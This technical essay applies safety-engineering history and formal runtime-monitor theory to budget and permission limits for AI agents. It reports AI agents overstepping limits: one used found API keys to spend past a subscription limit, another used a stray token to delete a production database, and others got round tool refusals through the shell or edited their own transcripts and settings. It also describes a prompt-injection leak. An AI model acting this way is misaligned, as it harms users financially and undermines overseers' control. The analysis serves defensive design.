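The US Food and Drug Administration eventually concluded that software alone could not assure safe operation. One change to the machine added a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after one pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as an independent protection against a wide range of hardware and software faults. The circuit works without any information about the prescription or the state of the program. Leveson and Turner also advise engineers to keep standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective three decades later, Leveson notes that software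 often controls the hardware backups that remain, which can make them depend on the software they are meant to guard against.

### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stockbrokers in the United States must apply numerical limits to software that trades too fast for people to supervise. The Securities and Exchange Commission adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls designed to block orders that have an abnormal price or size, appear to be duplicates, or would exceed preset credit or capital limits. These checks use the price, size, number and source of the orders, not the reason for a trade.

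The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure at a broker that lacked adequate controls. Knight's order router split customers' orders, known as parent orders, into child orders for the exchanges. In July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new orders activated it. A counter had originally stopped the function once a parent order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting the function.

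When the market opened on 1 August, the old function began sending child orders with nothing to stop it. In 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. This was a runaway loop in ordinary software, and a monitor that only counted orders would have detected it.

Knight had controls, but most checked orders before they reached the router, where the fault was. None compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One control limited the price of orders, but it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, which included the 212 orders.

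The trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the router. The final positions totalled about $6.65 billion. If they had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second, so an automatic stop at that limit could have prevented nearly all of the loss.

The firm relied instead on people watching a display of completed trades. The display did not include the limits, raised no alarms and became inaccurate at high volumes, much as the Therac-25's dose chambers did when overloaded. Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but staff did not generally review such messages. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the faulty function there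 too.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. It noted that Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, so the firm knew how to build them.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced a related problem in the early 1970s. It wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer, even though any of them might write a hostile program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism that carries out the checks must meet three requirements:

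1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. It must always be invoked.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests that are certain to be complete.

Anderson argued that any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism and must itself meet the first and third requirements. One commercial computer of the time had hardware that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of its operating system ran with this check suspended, even when acting for a user. The operating system therefore counted as part of the mechanism, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely.

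The same reasoning applies to an agent's spending limit. The code that enforces the limit may be only ten lines long, but if it runs inside the host runtime and other code there can change its running total, that other code becomes part of the monitor, and a programmer must trust it as well.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They stressed that it also covers startup, shutdown, recovery and maintenance, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Both points apply to agent budgets, because an agent that keeps crashing gets a fresh budget each time if a restart resets the count, and a monitor that counts by access key cannot identify which agent spent the money if several share a key.

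Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended that systems refuse access by default and allow it only in listed cases. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, which people soon report, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something that should have been blocked and may go unnoticed.

Being content-blind helps a monitor meet the third requirement, because counting takes little code. It doesn't help with the other two, which depend on where the monitor sits.

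### Five places to enforce a limit

A developer can put a check inside the agent's own process, for example in the code of a single tool, or at the point where the host runtime handles every tool call. The operating system can restrict the programs the agent runs. A gateway, which is a server between the agent's machine and outside services, can check outgoing requests. The provider of a model or another paid service can limit the use of an account.

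| Place | What it can measure | How activity can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Code in one tool | Calls to that tool | The agent uses another tool |
| Host runtime | All tool calls and its own model queries, with the agent's identity | A tool call starts a program that acts by itself |
| Operating system | Processes, files, processor time and connections | The activity takes place on another machine |
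| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, with their sizes and often their costs | A program connects to the service directly |
| Provider | All use of an account or access key | The agent uses another account or another provider |

The host runtime usually has the most detailed information about the agents, but one permitted call can start a program whose later actions the runtime never handles.

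The operating system can also apply a rule to that program and to anything the program starts. However, it cannot directly measure tokens or money, and it may not be able to distinguish two agents running in the same process.

A gateway can measure token use and spending only for requests that pass through it, so the operator has to block direct connections by other means. It also helps to keep the real access keys on the gateway and give the agent a substitute key that works only there, so that a program that finds another route has no working key.

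A monitor at the provider is the hardest for an agent to tamper with, and it counts all use of an account, whichever program sent the request. But it covers only that provider's service and often cannot distinguish between agents. The customer also has to rely on the provider's definition of a limit, and reaching that limit may only trigger a warning.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) rates how well common defences meet Anderson's three requirements. Li and colleagues find that rules written in the agent's prompt fail all three, since the model may ignore them and other text in its input can override them. Hooks, which are checks the host runtime makes around tool calls, meet the first two and partly meet the third. Sandboxes, which confine the whole agent, meet all three. Li and colleagues add that a check outside the model is unavoidable only on the path it covers, and their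 tests include several examples of a second path that the check does not cover.

### What coding agents enforce

Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three used the same model, and each run took place in a fresh container without internet access. In scripted runs, a program issued the tool calls in place of the model, to test what the host runtime would block regardless of the model's behavior. In the other runs, the model chose its own actions, and the team repeated each case five times. They tested each permission mode separately, including a bypass mode meant to skip approval requests.

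The first experiment tested whether an agent could write a file outside its assigned folder. In bypass mode, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused, but the file tools in Claude Code and Codex CLI did not. A shell command could write to the same place under all three in that mode. When the model made its own choices in Gemini CLI, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused. It used the shell to finish its task, without any instruction to evade a control.

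Outside bypass mode, Codex CLI confined the agent with an operating-system sandbox, and Claude Code asked for approval.

The second experiment tested network access. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine the agent is trying to reach, but a shell command reached an internal machine under all three products. With a real model, the agent reached it in all five runs of Codex CLI and one of five runs of Gemini CLI, and never tried in Claude Code. The model was the same throughout, so Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions and tools each product gives it.

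In bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files, though the team did not test whether the new settings would take effect. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own session transcripts. When a session resumed, all three products accepted a forged entry in the saved transcript as a message from the user. A monitor that takes its counts from a log the agent can edit therefore fails Anderson's first requirement, that it be tamperproof.

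Claude Code and Codex CLI can also use a language model to approve actions. Li and colleagues replaced this model's answers with five kinds of fault, such as an empty reply or a dropped connection. Both products blocked the action every time, though after one to three minutes of retries. Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can write to. The team did not try to trick either model into approving something harmful.

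Subagents had the same permissions as their parents. In 45 runs covering every product and mode, a subagent could write outside its folder exactly when its parent could. Two of the products could not reliably stop background tasks. Claude Code reported that it had stopped one and removed it from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping them. Codex CLI stopped the correct process.

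The results apply to particular versions running without a user present. Five identical outcomes in five runs are also weak evidence of how often something happens. Li and colleagues calculate that the true rate could be as low as 57%. The small number of runs does not limit the scripted results, because a script makes the same calls every time.

Under all three products, one process could also read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user. Programs often keep access keys for paid services there, and an agent that can read a key can usually spend money with it.

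### A limit on the wrong account

In July 2026, a developer received a bill for spending of this kind. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes how the developer split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex CLI sessions. The sessions ran on a ChatGPT subscription, which has a usage limit. The developer told them to continue until the work was complete and not to use the ChatGPT website, but did not mention OpenAI's API, a separate service that charges by the token.

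One session reached the subscription limit. It also wrote Python scripts that sent the work to the API, using a key from the settings file of the developer's own application. That file was several folders above the one the session was running in. dev112 says the session wrote the scripts after reaching the limit. But according to the line numbers quoted in the post, the first script appears at the start of the transcript and the limit notice at the end, so the order is uncertain.

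In one day, the scripts made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. They could also use Google's Gemini service, and dev112 reports charges there too but cannot separate them from the application's normal use.

Codex started a Python script that made the API calls as a separate process, so none of them appeared in Codex's own request log. OpenAI's support staff explained that API traffic from such scripts is billed separately from the subscription. A monitor in the host runtime would have recorded a few shell commands with small inputs and unremarkable results, but not the API calls that incurred the charges.

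The developer had also set a monthly spending limit of $600 for the organisation's API account, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The July bill was $812.47, and would have been about $360 without the $453 day. dev112 says the limit behaved like a notification and did not stop the spending, but does not claim that it malfunctioned. Automatic top-ups charged the developer's card three times during the incident, for a total of $329.25.

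This is one user's account, supported by billing records and extracts from the transcript. OpenAI staff replied that they were reviewing the case, then closed the thread without publishing a finding. Some forum members blamed the user because the agent could access the key, and the developer accepted responsibility for the setup.

The two limits failed for different reasons. The subscription limit stopped the session from using the subscription but did not cover the API, which was a separate account. The $600 limit covered the API account but, like the $2 million limit at Knight Capital, evidently did not block requests.

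The developer's remedies included removing the key from the file, replacing it, and telling agents to stop when they reach a usage limit. That instruction works only if the model follows it. dev112 argues that protection has to apply to the key itself, through a budget for each key at the provider or storage that the agent cannot read. Either measure would have covered the Python scripts, although a budget would have done so only if the provider refused requests once it was spent.

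## What a monitor can enforce without reading content

Even a limit that covers every route and can block actions needs a rule that a monitor can enforce. Some rules are impossible for any monitor to enforce because they depend on what the agent will do later. Others are impossible only for a content-blind monitor, because they depend on information its event records omit.

### Safety and liveness

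Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied mechanisms that watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor both belong to this class. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that a rule must meet for such a monitor to enforce it:

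- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- A run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties. Let P(σ) mean that a run σ obeys the rule. P is a safety property if every run σ that breaks the rule has a finite beginning σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every run τ that starts with σ′.

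"Never more than 100 calls" is a safety property. A run violates it at the 101st call, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore enforce the limit by counting calls and halting the agent just before the 101st.

A monitor can never be certain that an agent has broken the rule "the task eventually finishes", so it can never halt the agent for breaking it. After 100 calls, or a million, the agent might still finish on the next one. This rule is a liveness property, which means that every finite run can continue in some way that satisfies it.

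The first condition also excludes rules that can't be checked from a single run. Suppose an agent's emails must reveal nothing about a customer database. They break this rule if the agent would have written different emails had the database been different, and a monitor can't determine that by watching one run. It can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as blocking all emails after the agent opens the database. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless emails.

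Some safety properties are unenforceable too. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because the clock keeps running. Similarly, a monitor can enforce "no tool calls after 5 pm" but not "the report is ready by 5 pm", because halting the agent at 4:59 won't produce a report. If a waiting limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting the program does prevent a violation.

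### An automaton for one rule

Schneider describes enforceable rules as security automata. An automaton is a set of states with a list of the events that lead from one to another. This one, adapted from Schneider's example, forbids an agent to send email after it has read a file:

```
             read file                send email
[no file read] -------> [file read] -------> HALT
      ^
    start

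Any other call is allowed and leaves the state unchanged.
```

The monitor starts in the left-hand state and follows the arrows as the event records arrive. It needs only the names of the tools and one bit of memory. A limit of 100 calls would need 101 states, so it is easier to write with a counter n. If n is below 100, the monitor allows the call and adds one to n; otherwise, it halts the agent. An operator can enforce several rules at once by running several such automata side by side, since any one of them can halt the agent.

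The diagram matches the intended rule only if "send email" covers every way of sending email. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some deeply buried, and that the rule's author must find them all. If an agent sends email from a shell command, the event record contains only the tool name "shell", so the automaton allows the call.

A safety property is also well suited to proof. If a rule holds at the start and every allowed action preserves it, it holds throughout every run. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that uses a language model to write such proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The proofs establish seven properties of the engine's test policy for every finite sequence of allowed actions.

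Even so, a computer cannot check every possible set of rules in advance. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) considers whether a program can determine if a rule set would ever block anything, a basic test for mistakes. No program can do this in general if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. A program can do it if the counters only go up and each is compared only with fixed numbers, along with some further restrictions. Daily spending caps and call quotas meet these conditions. A count of running subagents does not, because it falls whenever one finishes, although a programmer can still check a simple rule of that kind by hand.

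### Holding actions back

Besides allowing an action or halting the agent, a monitor may be able to suppress actions or insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analysed such monitors, called edit automata, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They require a monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever it lets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it leaves a run unchanged if the run already obeys the rule. Monitors that can only halt a program can meet both requirements only for safety properties.

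An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded, then release them once the series is legal. For example, an agent that changes customer accounts might be required to finish by writing an audit entry. A monitor that could only halt the agent would have to refuse the first change, because the rule is broken until the entry arrives. An edit automaton can queue the changes and apply them only when the agent writes the entry.

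Ligatti and colleagues use the term "renewal properties" for the rules that a monitor can enforce in this way. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

Queuing fails when the program needs a real result from the action. A monitor can't hold back an email until the reply arrives, because there is no reply until the email is sent. This is a serious restriction for agents, which choose each action after seeing the result of the last. Queuing suits payments or deletions at the end of a task better than web searches in the middle of one.

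Ray considers monitors that must decide immediately before each irreversible action whether to allow it. These monitors can enforce only safety properties, so they are strictly weaker than edit automata. For example, only an edit automaton can enforce the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, because it can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A monitor that must decide at once may allow a payment that the agent never confirms, or refuse one that the agent would have confirmed.

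Even an edit automaton can't ensure that an agent stops. The agent might stop after any action, and the run would then be legal, so a transparent monitor has to let each action through as it comes. If the agent never stops, the monitor lets actions through forever.

### A budget in place of "the agent must finish"

Instead of requiring the agent to finish, an operator can limit it to N steps. This limit is a safety property because a run violates it at step N + 1, and the monitor only needs to count steps.

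Without a step limit, the monitor would have to predict whether the agent will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question, known as the halting problem, for all programs. An agent is also harder to predict than an ordinary program, since its next step depends on a language model and on replies from outside. A step budget avoids the need for prediction because the monitor only has to check whether the agent has finished by step N.

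A step limit causes some false trips. Suppose that out of 1,000 jobs, 990 finish within 100 steps, eight need between 100 and 400, and two would never finish. A limit of 100 steps stops ten jobs, including eight that would have finished. All ten have used the same number of steps by then, so the monitor can't use the count to separate the slow jobs from the stuck ones. A limit of 400 steps stops only the two stuck jobs, but they use 800 steps between them instead of 200. Rules based on lack of progress may stop some stuck jobs sooner.

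Schneider notes that a monitor enforcing a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it. By this standard, a monitor that forbids all activity enforces every safety property. An operator therefore has to judge a budget by the legitimate work it stops as well as the waste it prevents. A budget guarantees only that the run ends, so somebody has to deal with whatever the agent left unfinished.

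### Two runs with the same records

The limits described so far apply even to monitors that read everything. A content-blind monitor must also meet Ferrando's condition, given earlier, because it can't distinguish two runs that look the same to it. The proof is short and follows from how any monitor works.

A monitor gives the same verdicts on any two runs that produce the same records r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. It starts each run in state q₀, and each record r moves it from its current state q to a new state δ(q, r), which determines its verdict. If it is in the same state in both runs after k records, then record k + 1, which is also the same, moves it to the same next state. By induction, its state and verdict are the same in both runs after every record.

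A monitor that makes random choices may give the two runs different verdicts, but it is equally likely to stop either one. Even when the condition holds and a perfect rule exists, Ferrando's proof gives no practical way to find that rule.

### The deleted volume

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms (AI Incident Database, *Railway API*). *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane, 2026) gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It found a mismatch in the login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's hosting provider, Railway.

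The agent found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without realising that it also allowed deletions. The agent used it in one shell command to delete a volume through Railway's API. The command identified the volume only by a code, and the volume held production data. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups stored with the volume, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy.

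Crane later asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the mistake it describes is consistent with the rest of the incident.

Suppose the volume had belonged only to the test system, where deleting it would have been harmless. Railway identifies volumes by codes of a fixed length, so the command would have had the same number of bytes. The tool would still have been "shell", and a successful deletion could have returned a reply of the same size in the same time. A content-blind monitor in the host runtime could therefore have received identical records for the harmless deletion and the disastrous one. Hashes of the commands would have differed, but a hash does not indicate which volume is the production one.

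Reading the command would have helped only partly. A content-reading monitor could have blocked it for containing the word "volumeDelete", or flagged it because the token came from an unrelated file. But the command did not include the word "production", and the code alone was not enough to tell whether the volume was for production. To determine that reliably, a monitor would have needed Railway's own record of what the volume was for.

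One remedy is to add that fact to the event record as a label, "staging" or "production". A monitor can then distinguish the two runs and require a person's approval for production deletions without reading anything else. The label must come from a source that the agent does not control. *The Importance of Out-of-Band Metadata for Safe Autonomous Agents* (Akidau et al., 2026) treats the model, its process and its tools as untrusted, since an agent can ignore or alter information that passes through it. Here the agent apparently believed it was working on staging, so it would have unintentionally supplied the wrong label. The check must also run at a point that every deletion passes through, which here is Railway's API.

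Railway chose a different remedy after the PocketOS deletion. It extended to its API the 48-hour delay during which customers could already undo deletions made through its website, as its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May. Abdelwahab (2026), in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains for the company that the API had carried out the agent's request as it would one from any automated script. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume, and a Railway employee confirmed in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that API deletions were immediate and permanent.

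The delay works much like an edit automaton, which accepts an action now and carries it out later. When a monitor cannot tell two runs apart, it must treat them alike, but it can choose a treatment, such as this delay, that is tolerable for both. Waiting two days to delete a volume can save a business if the volume is in production, and adds two days of storage charges if it is a test volume. The delay is unsuitable only when someone needs the data gone immediately, and it helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

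The two companies disagree about some of the facts. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some for a single environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make this choice obvious. Railway kept separate disaster backups and later recovered the data.

### Records that differ only on average

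Harmful and harmless runs often produce different records some of the time. *The Oversight Gap* (2026), which studies monitors for leaks between customers of a shared system, gives a formula for the best result any monitor can achieve in such cases. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the records from harmless runs, and P₁ that of the records from harmful ones. The highest possible balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmless runs allowed and the share of harmful runs stopped, is

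½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of records. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

For example, suppose that 30% of harmful deletions and 10% of harmless ones come within a minute of a token's first use, and that the records differ in no other way. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.2, so no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Stopping every deletion within that minute reaches this limit, because it catches 30% of the harmful deletions and allows 90% of the harmless ones.

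Ray applies a classical result from statistics to the trade-off between missing harmful actions and blocking harmless ones. For any share of harmful actions that an operator is willing to miss, there is a minimum share of harmless actions that the monitor will wrongly block. No rule or combination of rules can go below this minimum with the same information. Additional information never raises the minimum and may lower it, so one trustworthy label can help more than a cleverer algorithm.

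This result covers a single decision. If a monitor refuses an action and lets the agent continue, the agent may try something else, so error rates measured on unmonitored runs aren't enough to predict how well the monitor will work. Ray ran 389 tasks containing attacks with and without language-model monitors. One monitor prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only when it was in place. Another monitor prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was in place. These monitors read content, but a content-blind monitor that refuses actions can also redirect an agent.

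### Two formal treatments from 2026

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that some monitors can prevent leaks without examining the text that causes them. In one example, an agent looks up a user's account number and then summarises an email. The email contains a hidden instruction to fetch a web address that includes the number, which would send it to the attacker. Before the agent receives the email, the monitor decides whether to let the agent read it. The monitor uses only the name of the source, so the email's contents cannot affect the decision.

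When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor puts up a fence by permanently withdrawing every tool that a hidden instruction could call. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that they could not also learn from some run of the reference agent. The fence theorem states that every plan is secure in this sense. The proof matches the two agents step by step. When the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it, and the reference agent waits.

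The proof assumes that:

- a trusted program carries out a plan fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text
- every call and every untrusted read passes through the monitor
- each hidden instruction causes a single call, at a time that does not depend on the secrets or on the monitor's replies
- the attacker cannot observe refusals or the timing of steps.

The first assumption excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the coding agents described earlier. The theorem also concerns only leaks, so it would not cover a deleted volume. A monitor can be secure in this sense without being useful, since one that refuses everything passes. For example, an agent that has to answer an email after reading it could not do so if the fence had removed its email tool.

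Dongol also examines budgets. In one case, an agent is allowed to send only one message, and a hidden instruction makes it send a password reset code before the planned reply. The injected message uses up the budget, so the monitor blocks the reply. In another, the agent sends its planned message before reading anything untrusted, which leaves no budget for an injected one. A budget limits only how many messages the agent sends, not which ones. Dongol wrote these proofs with help from Claude Code, and the proof assistant Isabelle checked them all.

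Ferrando studies how to combine monitors that receive different information and use different kinds of rules. One experiment used scripted sequences of actions for an agent that repairs computer systems and reports on its work. The first monitor checked the order of events using action names and yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person had given approval. Before a repair, it required an approval within the last six steps and a saved backup state within the last three. The second monitor read each report and its destination but had no history. Six of the 34 requests were unsafe. Each monitor alone let two of these through, but together they blocked all six and no safe requests. The first monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report falsely labeled "harmless". The second missed a repair without approval and one whose approval was too old. Ferrando designed the sequences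 to test these particular rules, so the results show that the monitors complement each other but cannot be used to estimate how often they would succeed in practice.

Another experiment demonstrated the indistinguishability argument. The monitor had to check that each report followed a person's approval for the same incident. With incident identifiers in its records, it made no mistakes. Without them, approval for incident A followed by a report on incident B looked the same as a legitimate sequence, and the monitor allowed it. When Ferrando instead removed the records of approvals, the monitor blocked both legitimate reports. Removing records that seem irrelevant can also cause errors, because a rule that counts steps will then treat an old approval as more recent than it is.

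Ferrando proves that a monitor prevents every violation of a safety property under four conditions. Every effect must pass through a point where the monitor can hold it back, the monitor must reject every action that would violate the property, the action must be blocked if the monitor rejects it or fails, and checks and effects must happen one at a time. Agents that work in parallel can easily violate the last condition. If two subagents check a shared budget at the same moment, both may find $5 left, and both may spend it.

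## Limits on tokens and money

A spending limit works like a step limit, except that the amount to add for each model call is harder to determine. The price of a call depends on how much text it contains and whether the provider has recently processed that text. A monitor gets the exact price only after the call has finished.

### Why long runs cost more than their length suggests

Providers charge different rates for different kinds of token. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), output tokens usually cost the most because the model generates them one at a time. Input tokens cost less, and cached input tokens, which the provider has already processed and can reuse, cost the least, typically a tenth of the normal input price.

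An agent sends its whole history again with every call. If the first call has an input of P tokens and each call adds T tokens to the history, call number k has an input of P + (k − 1)T tokens. Over N calls, the total is

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T.

With P = 2,000, T = 1,000 and N = 50, the provider processes 1,325,000 input tokens, although the last call contains only 51,000. A run of 100 calls would need 5,150,000, nearly four times as many. The formula assumes that the host runtime never shortens the history.

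Caching lowers the cost of resending text but does not eliminate it. In the 50-call run, 51,000 tokens are new and the provider can read the other 1,274,000 from its cache. At $3 per million new tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones, the input costs $0.54 instead of $3.98. The 100-call run costs $1.82 with caching, 3.4 times as much for twice as many calls.

*TurnCost* (Kumar, 2026) measured the effect in 600 recorded runs of coding agents. Cost grew with the number of turns to the power 1.23, so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while average tool result size explained only 4%. The recordings exclude runs that reached their turn limit, which are the ones a cap is meant to stop.

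Kumar calculates that with near-perfect caching, 98.6% of input tokens come from the cache, so a monitor that prices them all at the full rate overstates the cost about sevenfold. A $70 cap would then trip at about $10 of real spending. A monitor that assumes the cache always works can underestimate the cost. If a slow tool call delays the next query until the cache has expired, the provider charges the full rate for the whole history. In the example above, the input for call 51 would cost $0.16 instead of $0.02.

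A limit on tokens is only a rough limit on money. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38% of the tokens in tool results raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to look for the missing information.

### Four ways to enforce a cap

Suppose an operator wants to spend no more than $100.

The weakest method is an alert, which notifies someone when spending passes a set amount, such as $100, but does not stop it. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a case from late 2025 in which two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. The team had no budget limit and no live monitoring of costs. At that average rate, about $178 an hour, the agents would spend about another $10,700 if nobody read an alert for 60 hours over a weekend.

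A monitor can instead add up the reported cost after each call and refuse the next one once the total reaches $100. If the agent makes one call at a time, the overshoot is at most the cost of one call. If m calls can run at once and each costs up to c, the overshoot can approach m·c. For example, when the total is $99.99, 20 agents can all pass the check and each start a call costing up to $0.50, which could bring the total to $109.99.

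Reservation prevents this by setting the money aside first:

1. Before a call, the host runtime calculates the most it could cost, r. This is the price of the input without caching, plus the price of the longest output that the request allows.
2. The monitor refuses the call if r is more than the remaining budget. Otherwise, it immediately subtracts r.
3. The provider processes the call and reports its actual cost, c.
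4. The monitor returns r − c to the budget.

The monitor admits a call only if its reservation, added to the money already spent and reserved, stays within the cap, so spending can't exceed the cap as long as no call costs more than its reservation. With a $100 cap, $99 spent and reservations of $0.50, two of 20 calls can start, and the other 18 must wait for a refund. The monitor must check the remaining budget and subtract the reservation in one indivisible step, or parallel agents can claim the same money.

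Failed calls also need a rule, because a provider may charge for a response that never arrives. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, releases the reservation only if the call definitely never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it counts the full reservation as spent.

The provider can also enforce a cap on the whole account. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) recommends using such a cap as an outer limit around per-agent budgets. How far usage overshoots the cap depends on how quickly the provider updates its totals and whether it blocks calls once the cap is reached. The $600 limit in the Codex case evidently did not block calls.

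| Method | When spending stops | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | When a person responds | Rate of spending × time to respond |
| Check after each call | Before the next call | Cost of all calls in flight |
| Reservation | Before a call that might not fit | None, if every reservation is high enough |
| Cap at the provider | When the provider's total reaches the cap, if it blocks calls | Spending not yet in the total |

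### A catalogue of overruns

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed budget overruns from 2023 to 2026 in agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and discuss bugs. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, and either offered a budget setting or had a bug report about excessive cost. Khan searched the reports of 21 such projects for terms like "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of 167 candidates. These were the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken budget control, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases.

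Khan sorted all 110 reports, not only the 63 overruns, into eight groups by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 |
| Growing context | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No working budget control | 12 |
| Delegation to many subagents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently fails to pass to the provider | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 |

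A second person labelled the reports independently. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.837 for the type of report, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request. It was only 0.44 for the mechanism, so the counts in the table are rough. Some reports fit two groups, such as one where an agent kept retrying because the software ignored the user's limit on retries. The labels for type differ from the categories that give the figure of 63, so the high kappa for type does not confirm that figure.

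The catalogue shows that similar failures recur in independently developed software. It can't show how often they happen, because Khan chose projects partly for having had them and has no count of the runs that went well. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost problems and found similar reports in 12. This result makes it less likely that the original selection was unusual, but it still doesn't give a failure rate per run.

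The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150. A single call can be expensive. In one report, software inserted an image into a prompt as text, which produced an input of 254,201 tokens. In another, a component that tracked an agent's activity used up to 2 million tokens in one call. A monitor that checks the cost after each call can't stop the first call of this size.

Poor visibility of costs, the second-largest group, can also prevent the monitor from enforcing its budget. Khan simulated a provider that under-reports usage to a monitor with a $0.02 budget. When the provider reported half the true cost, 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the budget, and the average overshoot was 14%. When it reported a fifth, every session exceeded the budget, and the average overshoot was 138%. Comparing the total with the true bill after every third call reduced that average to 23%.

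### Tests of reservation

Khan compared reservation with five existing methods on a task based on a real bug, in which an agent keeps retrying a failed step. Three were the step limits built into the agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two added up the cost after each call, one inside the agent's program and one in LiteLLM, a gateway. All five exceeded the $0.02 cap in all 30 runs, whereas reservation never did. However, Khan had set the model to give nearly identical responses, so the 30 runs provide little more evidence than one would. Better evidence comes from 160 runs of reservation with varying amounts of randomness. No run exceeded its cap, and the monitor did not wrongly refuse any calls.

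Another test used a cap of $0.0054 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5:

| Method | Average spending, as a share of the cap |
|---|---|
| CrewAI, 5 iterations | 1,395% |
| AutoGen, 4 turns | 908% |
| LangGraph, 20 steps | 881% |
| Cost check inside the program | 168% |
| Cost check in LiteLLM | 168% |
| Reservation | 0% |

The step limits did badly because the price of a step depends on the model. With OpenAI's cheaper GPT-4o mini, the same three limits led to spending of 80%, 32% and 118% of the cap. The two cost checks overshot by the price of the call that crossed the cap. Reservation refused the first call, so the agent spent nothing and did no work. In separate runs without a cap, the same model finished on its own after spending about 66% of the cap amount. Reservation can therefore block affordable work when the budget covers only a few calls.

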